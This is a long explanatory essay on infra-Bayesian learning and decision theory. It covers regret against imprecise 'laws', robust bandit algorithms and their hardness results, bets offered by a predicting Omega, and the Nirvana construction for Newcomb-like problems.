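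The same difficulty arises between agents of equal size. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in that class may lie outside it. If Bob uses such a strategy, none of Alice's hypotheses describes it. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural, general class that contains a strategy for learning to do well against all its members. It remains open despite some progress.

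A commenter under Gelb's post doubted that irreflexivity matters for learning. Suppose a learner faces one of two hidden functions on graphs, which are sets of points with some joined by lines. The first function gives the size of the largest group in which all points are joined to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group in which none are. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either function for large graphs. But a learner that can choose the graphs can identify the function with one query by submitting *n* points that are all joined to each other. The first function returns *n* and the second returns 1. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the whole class of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute.

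Another commenter accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial. The commenter argued that, outside contrived cases, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. It is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a feasibly learnable class that contains an exact description of the universe.

This reply replaces the claim that irreflexivity makes learning impossible with the weaker claim that a grain of truth is unrealistic, which is still enough to motivate a different theory. The learner in the graph example also still has a problem, because knowing which function it faces doesn't let it compute the number for the next large graph. If its reward depends on that number, it needs a way to act well without predicting it exactly.

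### Laws

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, can describe part of the environment and leave the rest unspecified. A law assigns to each policy a credal set of distributions over histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. A fully specified environment is the special case in which each set contains one distribution.

The worst-case value of a policy π under a law Λ is

V(Λ, π) = min over P in Λ(π) of E_P[reward].

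The value of the law, V(Λ), is the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves under it. The regret of π against the law is V(Λ) − V(Λ, π). Regret therefore compares π with an agent that knows the law from the start but doesn't know how the environment will behave within it. If the law is true, the expected reward of π is at least V(Λ) minus this regret.

A class of laws is learnable if an agent can bring its average regret per step towards zero against every law in the class as it gets more time. An agent can learn a countable learnable class by giving every law a positive prior probability and choosing the policy with the highest average worst-case value. The infra-Bayesian update rule can then keep the agent's later choices consistent with that policy.

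Some classes of laws are not learnable. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. Under one law, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door leads to no reward. Under the other law, the rewards are swapped. No policy has low regret under both laws. Imprecision does not cause this failure, since both laws are complete descriptions and a precise Bayesian would also fail.

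An agent can find the true law in a learnable class without learning everything about its environment. Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits. Before each bit, it can guess, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or pass and earn 0.5. Its class contains two laws, "every even-numbered bit is 0" and "every odd-numbered bit is 0". Each law leaves the other half of the bits unrestricted, and those bits might come from a computation too large for the agent to follow.

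Under either law, the best policy is to guess 0 where the law fixes the bit and pass everywhere else, which guarantees an average of 0.75 per bit. An agent that doesn't know which law is true can guess 0 wherever the bit must be 0 under a law it hasn't yet seen broken, and pass otherwise.

If the even-numbered bits are all 0, every guess the agent makes about them is right. On the odd-numbered bits, it earns 1 per bit until the first 1 appears. It earns 0 on that bit, where passing would have earned 0.5, and passes on every odd-numbered bit afterwards. Its total regret against the true law is therefore at most 0.5, however long the stream is. It never forms a probability for the odd-numbered bits.

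A precise Bayesian has to assign those bits some probability. If it uses Laplace's rule and the odd-numbered bits follow Gelb's doubling runs, it guesses about two-thirds of them correctly and does better than it would by passing. If the environment makes each odd-numbered bit the opposite of the agent's guess, the agent earns nothing whenever it guesses one. The law's guarantee covers both environments.

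### The return of realizability

The theory's guarantees still require some law in the class to be true, and one can object that this is itself a realizability assumption. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, accept that an assumption remains but call it "much weaker and more realistic". In their example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe fairly well how the robot and the objects around it move, but not the behaviour of the people in the house, which may depend in obscure ways on the robot's earlier actions. A law can give precise probabilities for the objects' movements and allow a set of probabilities for the people's behaviour.

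A single exception can still make a law false. Suppose that one even-numbered bit in a million is a 1. The law about even-numbered bits is then false, and an agent that discards a law at its first exception will give up a rule that is almost always right. The designer could have loosened the law to "each even-numbered bit is 0 with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before". This version tolerates rare exceptions and lowers the guarantee only from 0.75 to 0.745 per bit.

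The designer could also add the law "anything may happen" to the class. The class would then always contain a true law, so realizability in the literal sense could not fail. But the value of this law is only 0.5 per bit, which the agent can get by always passing. The substantive assumption is therefore that the class contains a true law with a high value.

Several laws can be true at once, because a looser law is true whenever a stricter one is. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against every law in its class will earn at least about the highest value among the true ones. A designer can thus include strict and loose versions of the same law, and the agent benefits from the best version that holds. A single distribution offers no comparable way to leave part of the world unspecified.

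This answers much of the objection but not all of it. If the class contains only the strict law about even-numbered bits and "anything may happen", one exception lowers the guarantee from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the strict law was almost right. The designer has to anticipate how the laws might fail and include versions loose enough to remain true despite exceptions. The theory makes an incomplete hypothesis useful, but it does not generally protect an agent whose informative hypotheses are all slightly wrong.

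### Doing without a true hypothesis

Agnostic learning avoids the assumption. It compares the learner with the best member of a fixed class of strategies or predictors, whether or not any of them is good. Laplace's rule meets a standard of this kind, because it gives any sequence of *n* tosses at least 1/(*n* + 1) times the probability that the best fixed bias, chosen with hindsight, would have given it. This holds even for the coin with doubling runs, which the rule predicts badly because every fixed bias does.

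A Bayesian with a misspecified prior can often claim something similar. When observations are independent draws from one distribution that is not among its hypotheses, its beliefs usually concentrate on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to that distribution. But Gelb's coin never stays near one bias for long, so the beliefs have no single bias to settle on.

Agnostic guarantees become hard to get once the learner's actions determine what it sees. In an adversarial bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and the rewards may change in any way from round to round. Regret is usually measured against the best single arm in hindsight. With *K* arms and *N* rounds, the best achievable regret is of order √(*KN*), so for an agent with a million arms the guarantee is almost useless until it has played more than a million rounds. With infinitely many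 arms, the agent needs further assumptions, for instance that each round's reward is a linear function of the arm. In reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the environment, Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Other work keeps ordinary hypotheses and adds a penalty to the regret bound in proportion to how far the truth lies from the nearest one. This approach usually requires some hypothesis to be a good approximation in every state. A realistic model often works in familiar conditions and fails badly elsewhere, so its distance from the truth may be large even if it is useful most of the time.

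Regret against a law is measured relative to the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge is an easier target than the best arm in hindsight. This weaker standard allows the environment to respond to the agent's choices in any way the law permits.

### Robust bandits

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turned this idea into a bandit problem that she could analyse in detail. Later papers call such problems robust bandits. The learner knows the class of possible hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. An adversary secretly picks one hypothesis *h*\* before play begins. Each round then has four steps:

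1. The learner picks an arm *x*.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set *h*\*(*x*).
3. Chance draws an outcome *y* from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner collects the reward *r*(*x*, *y*).

The value of the true hypothesis is the best worst-case expected reward of any arm,

V\* = max over *x* of min over P in *h*\*(*x*) of E_P[*r*(*x*, *y*)],

and the regret over *N* rounds is *N*V\* minus the learner's expected total reward. The adversary need not be an actual opponent. Kosoy treats it mainly as a metaphor for whatever is too hard to model.

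Her main illustration is a computer that sets a city's traffic lights each day. In a simplified version, residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, and the road to each crosses a third road at one intersection. The learner doesn't know the average number of these leisure trips or of trips on the third road, but both averages are constant. The split between beach and cinema may depend on the weather, the films and the lights.

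To illustrate the worst case, suppose every light has a 60-second cycle and there is one trip on the crossing road for every two leisure trips. Kosoy's formula then gives the following total waiting times, in seconds per leisure trip.

| Red light on beach road / cinema road | Everyone goes to the beach | Even split | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s / 30 s | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 s / 40 s | 11.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 |

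The first setting is the best worst-case choice, because equal red lights make the division between beach and cinema irrelevant. The learner still has to find out how the number of trips on the crossing road compares with the number of leisure trips. If the two were equal, the red lights on the leisure roads should last 40 seconds instead of 30. A standard bandit algorithm designed for arms with fixed average rewards doesn't suit this problem, because the division of leisure trips can change daily. Adversarial algorithms don't suit it either, because there are infinitely many settings and a small change to one might abruptly change what drivers do.

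Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that its observations have not ruled out. It plays the best arm of the hypothesis with the highest worst-case value until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set. It then discards the hypotheses that fit the average badly and repeats the process with the rest. The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the environment will do within it. The agent either earns what it expected or learns from the outcomes that its optimism was wrong, which can happen only a limited number of times.

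For hypotheses that impose linear equations on the average outcome, Kosoy proves that regret against the true hypothesis's worst-case value grows no faster than √*N*, apart from logarithmic factors, where *N* is the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is therefore about ten times as large, and the bound on regret per round is about a tenth as large. The bound depends on the dimension of the hypothesis class and on two less familiar quantities, *S* and *R*, but not on the number of arms. *S* measures the angle at which the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. If the cut is nearly tangent to the edge of that set, a small error in locating it can greatly change which outcomes seem possible. *R* behaves like a measure of how badly scaled the problem is. She constructs examples showing that no bound of this form can omit either quantity.

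Regret grows only with the logarithm of *N* if the hypotheses are separated by a positive gap. One sufficient condition is that an inferior arm's highest possible expected reward is below the best arm's lowest by a fixed margin. This is a strong requirement when the credal sets are wide.

The restriction to equations limits how designers can allow for exceptions. Loosening a law, for example to "with probability at least 0.99", makes it more likely to be true, but it also turns the law into an inequality, which can be much harder to learn. Kosoy found that simple problems with inequalities often had poor regret bounds. For one family of them, described by a dimension *D*, she proves that regret over *N* rounds must grow at least as fast as *N* to the power (*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1). The exponent is 0.8 when *D* is 11 and 0.98 when *D* is 101, so regret per round falls very slowly when *D* is large.

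### Bounds for more general decisions

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to any problem in which an agent repeatedly makes a decision and sees an outcome. A decision can be a whole policy for an episode, so the framework includes episodic reinforcement learning. They asked when a learner can keep its regret below the number of rounds raised to some power less than 1.

The answer uses a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Suppose the agent has an estimate of how its environment responds to each decision. Some laws could have produced nearly the same outcomes as the estimate for the decisions the agent is likely to make, so those decisions provide little evidence against them. The coefficient is the largest regret such laws can cause when the agent chooses its decisions to minimize that regret. If the coefficient falls quickly as the allowed mismatch between law and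 estimate shrinks, a law that would cause high regret also produces outcomes that differ detectably from the estimate.

Appel and Kosoy prove that the class is learnable if the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of the mismatch and a good enough estimation method exists. If the coefficient falls more slowly than every power, no algorithm can learn the class at a power-law rate. The rates in their upper and lower bounds are far apart.

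For finite classes, the estimate comes from a simulated prediction market. Each law has a bettor that bets against the market's prediction whenever it lies outside what the law allows. The market sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true law would profit from repeated large errors, but its wealth can't exceed that total, so those errors must die out. The total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of laws.

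An additional bettor guards against overestimated rewards, a problem that precise hypotheses don't have. Suppose that, under a true law, an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. The actual average is 0.8, but the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the law, so the law's bettor has no reason to bet against it. The additional bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the reward, which forces the prediction down.

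For robust linear bandits, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the class, while Kosoy's earlier bound grew with its square. For reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power of that number but, unlike the new one, did not assume a limit on the total reward in an episode. The proof replaces each law with a looser one made of inequalities, so inequalities do not always prevent fast learning. None of these learners uses the infra-Bayesian update rule, which supports Kosoy's doubt that the theory's learning guarantees needed it.

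### What a computer can learn in time

Neither paper shows that its algorithm can run fast enough to be useful. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first such result for robust bandits. Their learner runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds *T* and the length of the problem's description, and its regret grows as √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. To count as efficient, a learner must also keep its regret below *T* raised to a fixed exponent less than 1, because otherwise a slow algorithm could qualify by postponing its calculations until enough rounds had passed.

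The result covers linear robust bandits in which the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome, and the solution set of those equations must not be nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner at first assumes that the adversary has little freedom and overestimates how good the arms are. When an arm's outcomes fall outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. The learner doesn't have to discover everything the adversary could do, because an option the adversary never uses doesn't hurt the learner.

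In a simpler version, the learner plays each chosen arm for a block of *n* rounds before checking the average outcome. The average has an error of about 1/√*n*, so blocks from which the learner learns nothing add about that much regret per round. Blocks that enlarge the ellipsoid may add up to *n* each, but there are only about log *n* of them. Total regret is roughly *n* + *T*/√*n*, which is about *T* to the power 2/3 for the best choice of *n*.

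The faster version checks after every outcome and ends a block once the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough, so a large surprise ends a block after a few rounds and an arm that behaves as expected can stay in use much longer. Over a million rounds, this reduces regret from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement after they gave it their notes, and that AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix under their direction.

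The remaining computational task is to choose the arm that maximises a score involving a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite this minimum as a maximum. An existing algorithm by Daniel Bienstock then solves the combined problem to any required accuracy in polynomial time.

No learner can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors, because this setting includes ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's average reward is a fixed linear function, and their worst-case regret was already known to grow at least as fast as √*T*. So in this setting, allowing the environment to vary within a law doesn't change how regret grows with time, although it can make the constants worse.

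Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

| Change to the setting | What Kosoy and Pathak find |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| Arms form a simplex instead of a ball | Efficient, using an adversarial bandit algorithm on the corners |
| Arms form a general polytope | NP-hard |
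| Equations may multiply the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome together | NP-hard |
| Finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy | Learning can still be hard |

The first hardness result matters most in practice because a simplex, the set of probability distributions over finitely many outcomes, is the natural choice whenever an outcome is one item from a list. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines each month and sees which of three symptoms occur, which gives eight possible outcomes. Kosoy's √*N* regret bound applies to this example, but the polynomial-time learner does not.

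In the simplex case, even an agent that knows the true law can't find its best arm efficiently. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. Kosoy and Pathak build a robust bandit whose best worst-case reward is proportional to the square root of that maximum number of lines. A fast learner could then be used to solve the graph problem, by running it against a simulated worst-case adversary and picking at random one of the arms it played. NP-hardness concerns the most difficult instances, so particular problems, including the doctor's, may still be manageable. But no efficient method exists for the whole class unless many other hard problems have one too.

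### What low regret leaves out

All of these bounds compare the learner with the worst-case value of a true law. If the environment is more favorable than that worst case, the learner may earn more, but it can also miss the opportunity and still have no regret. In the traffic example, if every resident goes to the beach every day, a learner that keeps both red lights at 30 seconds has a waiting time of 15 and zero regret against its law, although the 20/40 setting would reduce the wait to 11.7.

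The same gap appears in repeated games. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly at random guarantees an average payoff of zero, and no strategy guarantees more against an arbitrary opponent. An agent that chooses this way therefore has no regret against the law "the opponent may play anything", even if its opponent plays rock every time. An adversarial bandit algorithm would learn to play paper, because its benchmark is the best single move in hindsight. With only three moves, this stronger benchmark is achievable, so the agent has little reason to use the weaker one.

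A designer can recover some of what the benchmark leaves out by adding stricter laws, such as "everyone goes to the beach" or "the opponent always plays rock". The agent's reward must then approach the value of the strictest law that is true and useful. In Appel and Kosoy's market, doubling the number of laws adds only a small constant to the bound on estimation error, but the designer still has to think of each pattern in advance. If the agent that watches the stream of bits passes on every bit, it has zero regret against the law "anything may happen", even when every bit is 0.

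## Bets offered by a predictor

An environment that makes each bit the opposite of the agent's guess has to predict the guess. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb argues that a bookmaker with this ability can exploit a precise Bayesian but not an infra-Bayesian. Her example involves a predictor called Omega, a precise Bayesian called Bob and an infra-Bayesian called Ingrid.

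### Why Bob bets and Ingrid declines

Omega has two yes-no questions, and the four possible pairs of true answers are equally likely. In each round it asks one of the questions, and the agent may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega knows the true answers and can predict how the agent would respond to either question.

Bob assumes that his answer doesn't influence the truth. Suppose he gives yes a probability of *q* after hearing the question. A bet on yes is then worth 2.1*q* − 1 and a bet on no is worth 1.1 − 2.1*q*. The two values add up to 0.1, so at least one is 0.05 or more. No single distribution that respects Bob's assumption gives him a reason to decline.

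If Bob would answer yes to both questions, Omega can ask one that he gets wrong unless both true answers are yes. The same goes for any other pair of fixed answers, since each pair is entirely right only one time in four. Bob's average payoff is therefore

¼ · 1.1 − ¾ · 1 = −0.475.

Omega needs the two answers to be independent. If they were always the same, Bob could say yes to both, be right about both half the time, and gain 0.05 on average.

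Ingrid's credal set contains every distribution in which the four pairs of answers are equally likely, however Omega's choice of question depends on them. Under one of these distributions, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, so betting on yes every time averages −0.475. For every other pair of fixed bets, some distribution in the set gives the same average. Betting on only one of the questions has a slightly lower worst-case average, −0.5, because Omega might ask that question exactly when Ingrid would be wrong. Declining averages 0 under every distribution in the set, so Ingrid declines.

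### Whether this is a Dutch book

Gelb calls this a Dutch book with a guaranteed loss, which is too strong. In a classical Dutch book the bettor loses in every state, but Bob wins any given round with probability 1/4. Over 100 rounds he still loses 47.5 on average, and his chance of finishing ahead is below 1 in 100,000.

Omega also knows things that Bob doesn't. In the classical argument, as Armendt (1993) sets it out in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, the bookmaker knows the agent's odds but knows nothing about the world that the agent doesn't. Without that condition, the argument would count coherent bettors as incoherent, since anyone who already knows the result of a race can take money from them. Bob also doesn't have the flaw that Ramsey saw behind a sure loss, which is valuing the same thing in two ways. He puts one value on each bet, and it is too high because he is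 wrong about how Omega picks its questions.

A wider definition comes closer to Bob's case. In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani (2022) count a set of bets as a Dutch book if its average payoff is negative in some states and positive in none, where the average uses the true probabilities of what the agent might discover. In their example, Larry takes the first bus that comes, which goes to one of three places where there may be fireworks. If he finds none, he bets on which of the other two places has them, winning 9 or losing 10. Which place he favours depends on where he has ended up. Wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to hold the winning bet or the losing one, so he loses 0.5 on average in every state.

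Catonini and Lanzani prove that any error about how the evidence depends on the state exposes an agent to a book of this kind, even if the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Bob's mistake therefore exposes him to such a book, but it must consist of some other set of bets than Omega's, because Bob wins 1.1 from Omega in the state where both his answers are right.

Suppose Bob would say yes to both questions and thinks Omega's choice of question is unrelated to the truth. Each time Omega asks a question, a bookmaker offers Bob a side bet. Bob wins 2 if the answer to that question is yes and the answer to the other is no, loses 1 if the answers are the other way round, and otherwise gets nothing. He gives winning and losing a probability of 1/4 each, so he values the side bet at 0.25 and takes it. But when only one answer is yes, Omega always asks the question whose answer is no, so Bob never wins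 the side bet and loses it half the time.

An agent with a credal set would accept the same side bet if Omega's choice were independent of the truth under every distribution in its set, so precision isn't the cause of this loss. Ingrid avoids the loss because her set doesn't fix how Omega's choice relates to the truth.

### If Bob knows how Omega works

If we tell Bob everything about Omega's method, whether he still bets depends on how he calculates the expected value of an action. Under evidential decision theory, he uses the probabilities he would have after learning that he had taken the action. If he learned that he had given either answer, he would think it wrong with probability 3/4, so he declines. Under causal decision theory, he counts only what the action causes. The question and its true answer are already fixed when he speaks, so he still expects to gain at least 0.05 from one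 of the two bets.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses an almost identical case against causal decision theory. A buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right with probability 0.75. Whichever box the buyer takes, he loses $0.25 on average. But a causal buyer reasons that at least one of the boxes has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing the money, so he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it. He therefore buys a box, while an evidential buyer buys neither.

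They also remove the seller's advantage in knowledge by letting an outside predictor fill the boxes, so the seller doesn't have to look inside. A similar change works for Omega's bets, in which a third party picks the questions and a bookmaker who doesn't know the answers offers the bets. Bob still accepts if he reasons causally.

The seller can turn the expected loss into a sure one by offering, the day before the sale, to call it off for $0.20. The causal buyer foresees that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. A causal Bob would likewise pay 0.40 to cancel a round of Omega's game. He now gives the same bet two different values, −0.475 the day before and at least 0.05 when he hears the question.

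So Bob loses either because he doesn't know Omega's method or, if he does know it, because he reasons causally. His single distribution isn't the cause in either case. Gelb anticipates part of this, but says that Bob can avoid the loss only by giving up his assumption and accepting an odd causal structure. That underrates the evidential reply, since Bob can treat his answer as evidence about the truth without supposing that it changes anything.

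### If Bob learns from his losses

Over many rounds, Bob might work out what is happening, but learning which answer is usually right won't help him. If yes keeps losing, he will switch to no, and Omega will foresee the switch. If Bob uses any fixed rule to choose his next answer from his past results, Omega can apply the same rule to predict that answer.

Bob needs a hypothesis about betting itself, such as "whatever I answer is wrong three times in four". Suppose he initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 1/1000 and otherwise thinks each answer has an even chance of being right. Every loss multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 1.5, and every win halves them. He stops betting when the probability of the hypothesis passes about 0.095, which takes roughly 40 rounds and costs him about 19. After that he declines every time, as Ingrid does.

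Irreflexivity, an agent's inability to hold hypotheses more complex than itself, doesn't prevent Bob from holding this hypothesis, because he can count how often he loses to Omega even though he can't simulate it. A predictor with a less regular strategy could be harder to detect, and then Bob's safety depends on whether his designer foresaw the pattern. Ingrid's designer only had to foresee that Omega might choose its questions in some harmful way.

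### Randomness that Omega can read

Bob can also beat Omega by tossing a fair coin that Omega can't predict and betting on yes for heads and no for tails. He is then right half the time whichever question Omega asks, which earns him an average of 0.05 a round. Ingrid can do the same, and if she trusts the coin, maximin requires her to bet, because a guaranteed average of 0.05 is better than 0. No strategy guarantees more, since Omega could pick its questions at random, and every bet would then average 0.05.

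The two agents still differ in that Bob is allowed to toss the coin but has no reason to. If he thinks yes is even slightly more likely than no, he prefers a plain bet on yes, and Omega can predict that. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same weakness in the causal buyer, who considers randomizing only when the two boxes seem equally good, a tie that an extra cent in one box may break.

An opponent may also be able to punish randomizing. The outcome of a fair coin toss is unpredictable, but an agent's decision to toss the coin may be as predictable as any other decision. In one version of the box sale, the seller watches the buyer and empties both boxes if the buyer uses a coin. The buyer then chooses without one and loses money as before. Omega can't do this to Bob because it controls only the choice of question.

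Infra-Bayesians have a more general reply, that Omega might be able to read or exploit the agent's random numbers. They use deterministic plans for the same reason. Diffractor and Vanessa give the examples of a nanobot too small to hold a good random number generator and a chip that favours zeros in a strong magnetic field.

Even a small leak can make Bob's game a losing bet. If Omega can read the coin in a fraction *r* of the rounds, the average payoff is 0.05 − 0.525*r*, which falls below zero once *r* exceeds about 0.095. Ingrid will bet if she is sure that the leak is no more than 5 percent, and decline if she thinks it might be 10 percent. A biased device can also make the agent lose. If the device says yes 60 percent of the time and Omega knows this, Omega can ask a question whose answer is no in three rounds out of four. The agent is then right 45 percent of the time and loses an average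 of 0.055 a round.

This reply keeps the example relevant for a program whose opponent has a copy of its source code and can read its random numbers. But it doesn't show that the program needs a set of distributions, because a Bob who used evidential decision theory and thought the leak was 20 percent likely would also decline.

### The Nirvana construction

Omega works against the agent, so pessimism about its choices is enough to protect Ingrid. But some predictors reward an agent for what they expect it to do, and then pessimism alone leads to bad choices. In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers the agent a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B. Box B holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take box B or both boxes.

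Suppose the agent has Knightian uncertainty about what is in box B. Taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 and taking box B alone guarantees nothing, so a maximin agent takes both. Because Omega predicted this, the agent leaves with $1,000.

The agent's hypotheses leave out the link between its policy and the contents of the box. In reinforcement learning, an environment responds to the actions an agent has taken, not to what the agent would do in other circumstances. Diffractor and Vanessa rebuild the link from ordinary environments, using what they call the Nirvana trick:

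1. For each policy the agent could follow, write down an environment in which Omega has already predicted that policy and acted on the prediction.
2. Add a rule to each environment that sends the agent to Nirvana, a state of infinite reward, if it ever acts against the prediction.
3. Give the agent Knightian uncertainty over all these environments, and let it choose by maximin.

| Agent takes | Omega predicted box B only | Omega predicted both | Guaranteed |
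|---|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong prediction leads to infinite reward, so it can never be the worst case. The agent therefore judges each policy by what happens when Omega predicts it correctly, and takes only box B.

Kosoy defends the seemingly strange belief in an infinite reward on AXRP by arguing that the agent will never observe anything that contradicts it, because a reliable predictor never makes the mistake that would trigger the reward. The belief is harmless only with maximin, because a precise agent that gave some probability to each prediction would expect infinite reward from either choice and couldn't rank them.

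The trick also partly explains the preference for deterministic policies. An agent that chose by coin toss would contradict any fixed prediction half the time. Its expected reward would be infinite in both environments, so tossing a coin would look better than taking box B.

### Contradictions in place of infinite reward

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in Gelb's sequence, does not use Nirvana. Losses range from 0 to 1, and the agent tries to minimize its highest expected loss. The basic object is a contribution, like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction. A belief is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains every smaller version of each member, down to zero.

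The model treats a branch in which the agent acts against Omega's prediction as impossible, so that branch adds nothing to the expected loss. Because the agent guards against the highest loss, only the branches in which Omega is right again matter in Newcomb's problem. If we count $1 million as a loss of 0 and $1,000 as a loss of 1, the highest expected loss is 0 for taking only box B and 1 for taking both boxes.

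A contradiction ends the process, so it counts as zero loss in that round and every later one, which is the best possible result but still finite. This resembles a variant of Nirvana that Diffractor and Vanessa described in 2020, which gives a reward of 1 forever. They expected it to be more elegant and closer to learning theory than infinite reward, but to cover fewer decision problems. A later comment on their post says that what began as a "weird hack" now follows directly from the mathematics.

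### Which problems it covers

An evidential agent also takes only box B, so Newcomb's problem doesn't separate the two theories. Two other problems do.

In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay $1,000. He sends a letter only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or if there are termites and the owner won't. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But an owner whose policy is to pay loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for one whose policy is to refuse.

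In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, while refusing earns nothing. But once the agent learns that the coin landed heads, paying would only lose it $100, so agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse.

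| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both | Takes box B | Takes box B |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the best policy in all three. It fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where Omega fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only box B when it is full, which earns $1 million. But if Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes, it leaves box B empty, so the agent never sees it full and observes nothing that contradicts the prediction. This environment therefore stays in the agent's set as the worst case. The agent can guarantee only the $1,000 in box A, whatever it would do if box B were full, so it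 has no reason to prefer the better policy.

This version violates pseudocausality, which Kosoy describes on AXRP as the condition that the environment must not punish an agent for what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. If the condition holds, the agent's optimal loss in a repeated problem converges to the best achievable loss as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. The condition holds if Omega's decision depends instead on what the agent would do on seeing box B empty. Omega then fills box B if the agent would take only that box when it is empty. Such an agent always finds box B full, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000.

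Kosoy suggests that pseudocausality may be a reasonable test of which problems are fair, though she isn't sure. Adding noise can also fix the transparent case. Suppose Omega fills box B 1 percent of the time even when it predicts that the agent would take both. Each round then has a small chance of exposing a wrong prediction. With infinite reward, that chance is enough to make taking only the full box the best policy in a single round. In the fuzzy version, it lowers the expected loss by only 1 percent in one round, but a wrong prediction has only about a 5 percent chance of going unexposed for 300 rounds, so the same policy becomes best with enough rounds. An agent could produce the same effect by occasionally acting at random, but Kosoy finds this a little hacky.

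A precise Bayesian may wonder why these problems call for sets of distributions. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* objected that such examples show only that Bayesianism does badly with causal decision theory, and asked why one shouldn't combine it with updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looks best before any observations arrive. The objection is a good one, because the fuzzy formulation itself defines each problem by giving one distribution over outcomes for every policy, and defines the best policy as the one with the lowest expected loss. A Bayesian who knew those distributions could pick the best policy directly, even with transparent boxes and no noise.

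The construction lets an agent reach that policy with hypotheses of the usual kind, about actions and observations. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* says that an agent that learns from its environment can run the theory as code, and describes the theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, a relative of the updateless theory that chooses correctly in all these examples. But the guarantee still depends on the agent's class of hypotheses. An agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly must come to take one box to have low regret against the law for that problem, but the guarantee covers that law only if a designer has included it in the class.

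## What planning for the worst case costs

An agent that plans for the worst case gives up reward whenever conditions are better than that. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for a workshop paper in May 2026, and their results give some idea of how much reward is lost. The agent handles only small problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next except what it has learned. The last of their four tests measures the lost reward directly.

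### Three preliminary tests

The first test checks that the agent acts like an ordinary Bayesian when its set contains only one a-measure. Aryal and colleagues gave this agent and an ordinary Bayesian agent the same hypotheses about a two-armed bandit and the same random seeds. In all four environments, the two agents made identical choices and had identical regret.

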